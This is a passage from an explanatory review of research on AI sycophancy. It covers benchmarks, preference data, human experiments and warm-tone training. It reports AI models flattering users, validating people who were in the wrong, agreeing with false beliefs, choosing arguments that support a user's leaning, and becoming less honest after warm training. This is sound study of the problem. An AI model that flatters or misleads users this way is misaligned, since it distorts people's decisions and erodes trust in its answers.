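Shapira and colleagues tested this possibility in their study of in-context updating, in which models revise their answers based on information in the conversation. They gave two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. Then they added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied the sentence's source.

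The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed an unqualified third party, which fits the results of *BASIL*. But they followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than the user. When the researchers stated a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed sources with higher stated accuracy more often. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor.

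To compare sycophancy with useful updating, the researchers added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the correct answer on those, so that half of all suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. A test based only on users' suggestions would strongly favour Opus 5, even though it also rejected most suggestions from the reliable source. Sonnet 5 gave in to users much more often, but it distinguished more sharply between them and the reliable source.

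To reduce sycophancy, the researchers told models not to defer to users and also adjusted the internal activity of two small open models. These changes made the models defer less to users, but also less to reliable sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources depend partly on the same weights. In the small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers looked for the weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them to zero, out of billions. Sycophancy fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to such sources, about a third of the weights it found were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original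 search with fresh examples of sycophancy.

These results show that a sycophancy score should be reported with a score for accepting good corrections. They don't prove that a model must be either sycophantic or stubborn, since they don't rule out a model learning to change its answer a little for a weak source and a lot for a strong one, as Bayes' rule requires.

### One word for many behaviours

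Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Some papers fall into several groups:

| What the model defers to | Explicitly | Implicitly |
|---|---|---|
| Claims one can check | 44 papers | 11 |
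| Opinions and values | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI, differences between the behaviours accounted for only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings. The experts generally recognised unearned praise as sycophantic, but on average they were close to neutral about implicit deference to the user as a person, such as a softer tone or omitted criticism.

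Studies define and test sycophancy in different ways. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) describe several methods, including giving the user an invented identity and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. A model that changes its answer after that question may be unstable rather than sycophantic. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

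A model's sycophancy ranking can reverse depending on what the benchmark tests. A model can stick to correct arithmetic when users object and still approve of their bad behavior when they ask for advice. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while the advice benchmark ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least. ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the two benchmarks may not have tested the same version.

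### Protecting the user's self-image

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. An assistant can protect a user's face by validating her feelings, avoiding direct advice, or accepting her description of the problem. It can do any of these even when she hasn't stated a claim it could agree with, so the measures above would largely miss them.

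For each behaviour, the score is the share of the model's replies that show it minus the share of human replies that do. On 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Models accepted the user's framing in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

People who write in for advice may deserve sympathy, so Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. In a further test, they took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they are not in the wrong is following the user rather than a moral view. Some of the results, in percentage points for the first two columns, were:

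| Model | Extra validation in general advice | Extra validation when the user was in the wrong | Sided with both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 45 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52 | −1 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 76 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51 | 43 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 71 | 62% |

These models are now old, but the differences between columns matter more than the ranking. Qwen validated users the least in general advice but nearly the most when they were at fault. GPT-5 validated users far more than people did, even though OpenAI had trained it to be less sycophantic.

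A high score doesn't always mean the user has lost anything. If an assistant tells the baker that her excitement makes sense and then explains that the rent will make the plan fail, it has validated her feelings without hiding the facts. Accepting her assumption that sales will cover the rent is a more serious failure. The human baseline is also only a convenient reference point, since Reddit users can be harsher than a good adviser. The two-sided test doesn't need that baseline, but it allows only two verdicts, so a model whose actual judgment is that neither person did wrong will fail it.

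### Bias, echoes and lost information

None of these scores estimates the bias in the cheap-talk model, where the assistant wants the baker to invest $1,200 too much. That assistant would push every user in the same direction, whatever they believed. *BASIL* would record no extra shift for the user, and in the Pander Score the constant α would absorb the whole bias. Detecting the bias requires knowing the right answer, or at least comparing the assistant with one that has no stake.

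The Pander Score comes closest to the echo rate. Its slope would be 0.28 if 28% of replies repeated the user's confidence and the rest ignored it, or if every reply moved 28% of the way towards the user. The user would lose much more information in the first case. If she knew that every reply moved by the same fraction, she could reverse the shift and lose nothing. But if 28% of replies were unmarked echoes, she couldn't tell which to ignore. In the earlier example of yes/no verdicts that are right 90% of the time, she would get 0.29 bits per answer instead of 0.53.

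To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look at how replies scatter around the fitted line. To measure the lost information directly, they would have to vary the truth as well as the user's opinion, as the cheap-talk experiments did. They would also need to know how users interpret the replies, since the same reply can inform a suspicious user and mislead a trusting one.

This measure also misses the selective use of facts, because an answer can stay at 50% while giving four reasons for the user's plan and one against. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measures the share of an assistant's considerations that support the user's initial leaning. If the real evidence is evenly balanced, this would detect a factual sycophant, which misleads only by its choice of true facts.

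Most of these tests also use single exchanges, but an assistant's echo rate may change during a conversation. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of Claude conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback, as cited by Ye and colleagues. A low score on a single question may therefore understate how sycophantic the assistant is with a persistent user.

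## Whether truth and approval conflict in experiments

The two-target inequality makes failure unavoidable for an assistant only on questions where the truth is unwelcome, and RLHF amplifies agreement only if the reward favours it. So it matters how often people prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, and whether they still prefer it later.

### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the crowdworkers chose. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently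 had one of the largest effects, but the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

The researchers then tested the conflict directly with 266 misconceptions. For each one, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these false replies above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the false reply, though on the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time.

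Much of the 95% therefore came from the missing explanation. Crowdworkers, who compared the false replies only with explained corrections, also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the false reply were probably misled by it, not pleased that it agreed with them. Letting raters check facts would help when they are misled, but not when they know the truth and would still rather hear something else.

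The same preferences can also make a model repeat users' mistakes more or less often. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated these mistakes less often. But Claude 2 repeated them more often during its reinforcement learning.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets and separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. A language model judged each claim and scored how far each answer agreed with the user. (Its verdicts on whether agreement was appropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.) In the last two columns, the margin is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one:

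| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable answer | Chose the less agreeable answer | Margin for valid factual claims | Margin for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding the remaining pairs, in which both answers agreed with the user equally, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If raters had a similar preference for agreement when the user's claim was false, strong training could make an assistant habitually agree with false claims.

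But the last column shows that the preference may not carry over to false claims. For those, it nearly vanished in HH-RLHF, reversed in Community Alignment and grew in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. However, the datasets also differ in topic and in the models that wrote the answers. The margins are also raw counts, so a more agreeable answer may have won because it was better in some other way.

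Some of the pressure to agree comes from sources other than human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an automated judge whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Stressing these values raised inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points, though the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without further training.

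### Being told you were right

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how flattering answers affect the people who ask for them, which raters' choices don't show. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

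The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a friendly or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

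When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic adviser more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

The results for the imagined conflicts are good evidence that approval can conflict with helpfulness, because the reply people liked better left them further from outside observers' verdict. The third experiment used real conflicts, in which some participants may have been in the right, so it shows that the chatbot influenced people but not that it misled them.

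The first experiment is also relevant to whether a two-part reply can get around the two-target inequality. A friendly tone did little to make bad news welcome. It narrowed the sycophantic replies' lead in one measure of trust, but it didn't significantly affect rated quality or willingness to return. The experiment didn't test offering the user something else to be glad about, such as the shared kitchen in the bakery example.

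None of the three experiments had a neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes aren't quite the same as those in the three experiments, but the result suggests that ordinary flattery affects judgment less than the table implies.

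### Flattering advice that still helps

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares flattering advice with no advice. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money between savings and a fund, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 about some decisions but not others. Half of the chats used a prompt that told the model to help people feel confident in their leaning.

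If flattery pushes people further the way they already lean, it should widen the gap between those who lean towards a high figure and those who lean towards a low one. The table measures that gap in standard deviations of people's choices:

| Condition | Share of the AI's arguments that backed the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
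| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it brought the two groups closer together. It narrowed the gap by an at least marginally significant amount in ten of the 30 tasks and widened it in one. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the groups apart.

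Making the chatbot more sycophantic still wiped out most of the convergence, as the share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%. If the same rate held in the other direction, a chatbot with perfectly balanced arguments would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 instead of 0.22, but this is an extrapolation because nobody tested such a chatbot. A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, because there is no right amount to give a stranger.

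Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. They showed no sign of seeking AI advice mainly on the tasks where it brought people together least. So in this experiment, a company that made its chatbot more flattering than usual would have lost both approval and helpfulness.

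### How both results can be right

Suppose two bakers should each invest $15,000. Without advice, the optimistic one would invest $20,000 and the pessimistic one $10,000. Balanced advice brings both to $15,000, mildly flattering advice brings them to $17,000 and $13,000, and very flattering advice leaves them at $20,000 and $10,000. A researcher who compares mild flattery with no advice will therefore find that flattery helps, while one who compares strong flattery with balanced advice will find that it harms. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* made the first kind of comparison, while the *Science* experiments compared flattery with a reply that opposed the user. The results agree where they overlap, since more flattery left people closer to their initial position in both.

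The experiments also differ in subject matter. A chatbot can add a lot to a decision about tax because it can do the calculation, but it has much less information about a quarrel because it gets only one side's account. In the decision tasks, people converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts, which fits this explanation. People in the number puzzle had little besides the AI's examples to correct a mistaken guess.

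The findings about approval are also compatible. In the *Science* experiments, people preferred an adviser that took their side to one that disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants already had an adviser that mostly took their side, and didn't want more agreement. People may simply like a moderate amount of agreement. If so, developers who follow users' ratings will make their assistants somewhat sycophantic but won't keep increasing the sycophancy.

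### Three weeks of agreement

People gave most of these ratings within minutes of the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. One group had no AI, and the others discussed personal topics every other day with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging.

People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble than people with the neutral chatbot.

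They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the difference is small.

Three weeks may be too short to show whether people still approve of advice after discovering it was bad. A baker learns within months whether her sales cover the rent, and someone who gets poor advice about a friendship may never find out it was poor. The study didn't tell participants how good their advice had been, so it can't show whether later ratings would favour honesty.

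In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Participants in the *Science* study, by contrast, often described a sycophantic adviser as objective, but each had seen only one adviser. Comparing the alternatives may help people notice the difference, even if many still choose the sycophantic one.

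### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Developers could try to win approval by making a model sound warmer without changing what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this approach in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

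The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B scored lower on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the extra errors.

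To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before training. This is strong evidence that the conversations alone were not responsible, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, either with the original replies or with warm versions. They also built a smaller dataset from the kinds of task on which they would test the models, and wrote warm replies for that. The table shows the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

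| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm replies, matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 73% | 76% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 70% | 71% | 73% |

Training on the original replies did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones, and matching the training data to the tasks removed nearly all of the damage. After matched training, Llama also scored slightly higher on a counselling test and no lower on factual recall or medical knowledge. So at least one model became warmer without becoming less accurate on these tests.

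The two controls contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained small models on about ten times as many conversations, which may have disrupted those models more. The matched data also gave the models practice on the kinds of question in the tests, which could have hidden a harmful effect of warmth.

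Warm training may also make models less honest. On the MASK test, warm training on matched tasks lowered the honesty score from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues also trained versions that used warmth only for emotional support and a firmer or more direct tone elsewhere, which scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. The test has only 125 questions and the scores varied a lot between versions, but all three models scored higher when their tone depended on the task than they did after warm training.

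Neither kind of training reduced sycophancy much. On a forced-choice test, every version of the three models resisted the user's view less than 10% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers must target false agreement directly rather than rely on tone to remove it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They leave open whether these methods would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

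### Newer models

If newer models are less sycophantic than older ones and at least as useful, the older ones weren't at a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Models have become much more capable in that time, so greater usefulness hasn't required more of this kind of sycophancy or reduced it.

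This measure covers only the balance of arguments in a first reply. Pander Scores differ widely between current models, so current technology does not make the higher scores inevitable. But a low score may also come from stubbornness.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao models 12,165 yes/no questions based on real Chinese searches and let them answer "uncertain". They tested each model with and without step-by-step reasoning. When the user expressed a false belief, the share of correct answers fell in five of the six cases, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

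The researchers then added an instruction to judge the facts independently. With reasoning switched on, Qwen's share of correct answers rose by 7.2 points, so it had not been at a limit before. DeepSeek and Doubao became no more accurate. Without reasoning, both often changed correct answers to "uncertain". This can make a model look less sycophantic while making it less helpful.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the most direct comparison of approval and usefulness, using two models. Participants, who didn't know which model they were talking to, found GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable than the older GPT-4o and chose to keep it 5.6 percentage points more often. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 also brought people with opposite leanings together at least as much as GPT-4o did. If that convergence fairly indicates useful advice, GPT-4o was not at a limit, because a later model got more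 approval without helping people less.
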